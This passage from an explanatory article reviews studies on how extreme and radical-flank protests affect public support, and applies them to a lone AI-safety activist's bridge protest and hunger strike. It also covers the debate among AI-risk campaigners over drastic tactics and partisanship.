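Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). Participants learned about either a moderate protest or an extreme one, then said how much they supported the movement behind it. The extreme protests were highly disruptive or harmful to others, with tactics that included blocking highways and vandalism. The causes included animal rights and opposition to Trump and to abortion.

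In all six experiments, extreme tactics reduced people's support for the movement, and in five they also reduced support for its cause. The effect was largely the same whatever people's politics. People saw extreme tactics as immoral and found it harder to identify with the protesters. The dilemma in the title is that such tactics can also raise awareness and pressure institutions, so activists may gain attention but lose support.

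Reichstadter's protest was probably closer to moderate than extreme. He hurt nobody, damaged nothing and slowed traffic but did not set out to block it. The reader who liked that he mostly inconvenienced himself reacted much as these experiments would predict. The Friday afternoon delays, which were the worst, were the most likely to lose him sympathy.

The researchers also made sure that everyone in their experiments knew what the protest was about. Many people in Washington may have known only that a man was on the bridge, and if so, the protest could not have turned them against his cause.

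*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) examined how a movement's radical flank, its more extreme part, affects support for its moderates. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change, people read about a moderate group alongside another group that was either radical or not. They supported the moderates more when the other group was radical, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison.

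This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a radical group can lose support while increasing support for more moderate groups with similar aims. If that happened after the bridge protest, groups such as PauseAI and the veterans who demonstrated on Capitol Hill would have gained support.

This is less likely here for two reasons. In the experiments, radical tactics such as destroying property or using violence produced the effect, but radical demands alone did not. Reichstadter's demand for a permanent ban was radical, but sitting in a tent on an arch is mild compared with those tactics. The effect also requires people to compare two groups in the same movement. Few Americans could name a moderate group that opposes superintelligence, and someone who saw only a headline about the Iran war would have had no reason to think of one.

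The closest real case is from November 2022, when activists from the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on several days. For *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more.

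The study followed the same people through a real protest, which is a big advantage over an online experiment. But anyone in Britain could have heard about the M25 blockade, so the researchers had no comparison group that was certain not to have heard of it. A United Nations climate summit that month may also have made people think about climate groups. The researchers therefore found a link but could not prove that the blockade caused the change.

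Like the M25 climbers, Reichstadter protested from a height and disrupted traffic, but he had little else in common with them. They belonged to a well-known organization that had been in the news for months, and they had a single cause. Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. Reichstadter was alone, had left his own group, and had two main causes besides removing the president. Someone who agreed with him about Iran might have been put off by his views on AI, or the reverse. None of these studies tested that combination of causes.

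These studies are also not fully independent, because Willer and Feinberg worked on both sets of experiments and Simpson worked on both radical flank studies. All of the studies concern older and more familiar issues than AI.

No published study appears to have measured how an AI protest changed anyone's opinion. The closest work is a 2025 report by Social Change Lab, a protest research group whose staff worked on the M25 study. The report, as quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, found that most advocacy on AI had been "insider-focused" and argued that social movements may be "particularly well-suited" to a technology that changes so fast. This argument supports trying protest but doesn't settle whether a lone climber is a good way to begin.

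### The dispute over drastic tactics

People who fear AI have argued about whether such protests work since at least Reichstadter's 2025 hunger strike. Some who shared his fears publicly asked him to stop. They thought a hunger strike works only if the target could realistically give in or would look cruel for refusing, and that Anthropic would not abandon its business because one outsider had stopped eating. They also worried that the strike showed how frightened he was without explaining why the fear was reasonable, and that people might conclude only fanatics held it.

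The critics also argued that a company can wait out a hunger striker who is not prepared to die. If he is prepared to die, the movement may lose someone who could have spent years working for it, and others might copy him. One critic, who had talked to Reichstadter before the strike, thought he was acting mainly because it felt like the right thing to do and had no realistic plan for how it would stop anyone.

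Defenders replied that even if Anthropic did not give in, the strike could make a frightening idea easier to discuss in public and bring in others, as it had Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet in London. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. Trazzi told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come back every day and be "actually annoying."

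The critics answered that attention is a poor measure of success, since people also pay attention to cranks. They have the better argument when coverage includes little about the cause, as with most of the bridge headlines. But the defenders were right that drastic acts can recruit a few committed people, which may matter more to a tiny movement than its popularity with the general public. Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, has said that the group's protests are often very small because people who really understand the issue "tend to not like protesting."

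The bridge protest avoided some of the hunger strike's problems. Reichstadter was not threatening to die, although a fall could have killed him, and he did not need a company to respond. But this also meant that nobody could end the protest by giving him what he wanted. During the hunger strike, Anthropic's chief executive could at least have agreed to a meeting.

Transformer describes a wider disagreement about whether people worried about AI should seek a mass movement. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, warned that such a movement would associate serious organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters" and push lawmakers toward bad policies. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who co-wrote the M25 study, thinks experts underestimate the public. She pointed to Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked its tactics and the group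 said it had failed, but according to her organization's research, it made insulation a much bigger issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes.

Rogers accepts that a radical flank can also harm its movement, especially through violence, because the whole movement may then "feel tarnished." Reichstadter has avoided violence.

Reichstadter is more open to an objection from Felix De Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US, who said campaigners must avoid "at all costs" letting AI become a partisan issue, as climate change has. From the bridge, Reichstadter demanded a ban on superintelligence and the removal of a Republican president in the same statement. Many Republicans also distrust the AI companies, and Steve Bannon had signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but a conservative who agreed with Reichstadter about AI would have found it hard to join him.

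A ban on AI would need votes from people who support the president, which weakens the case for making everyone accept both causes at once. Reichstadter could reply that the causes cannot be separated, because an administration that wages an illegal war and uses AI to fight it will not ban the technology. That may be a good reason for one activist to care about both.

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with broad public support. The campaigners founded their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807, but slavery itself continued for decades. Reichstadter believes the point of no return may be only a few years away, in which case a twenty-year campaign would be far too slow.
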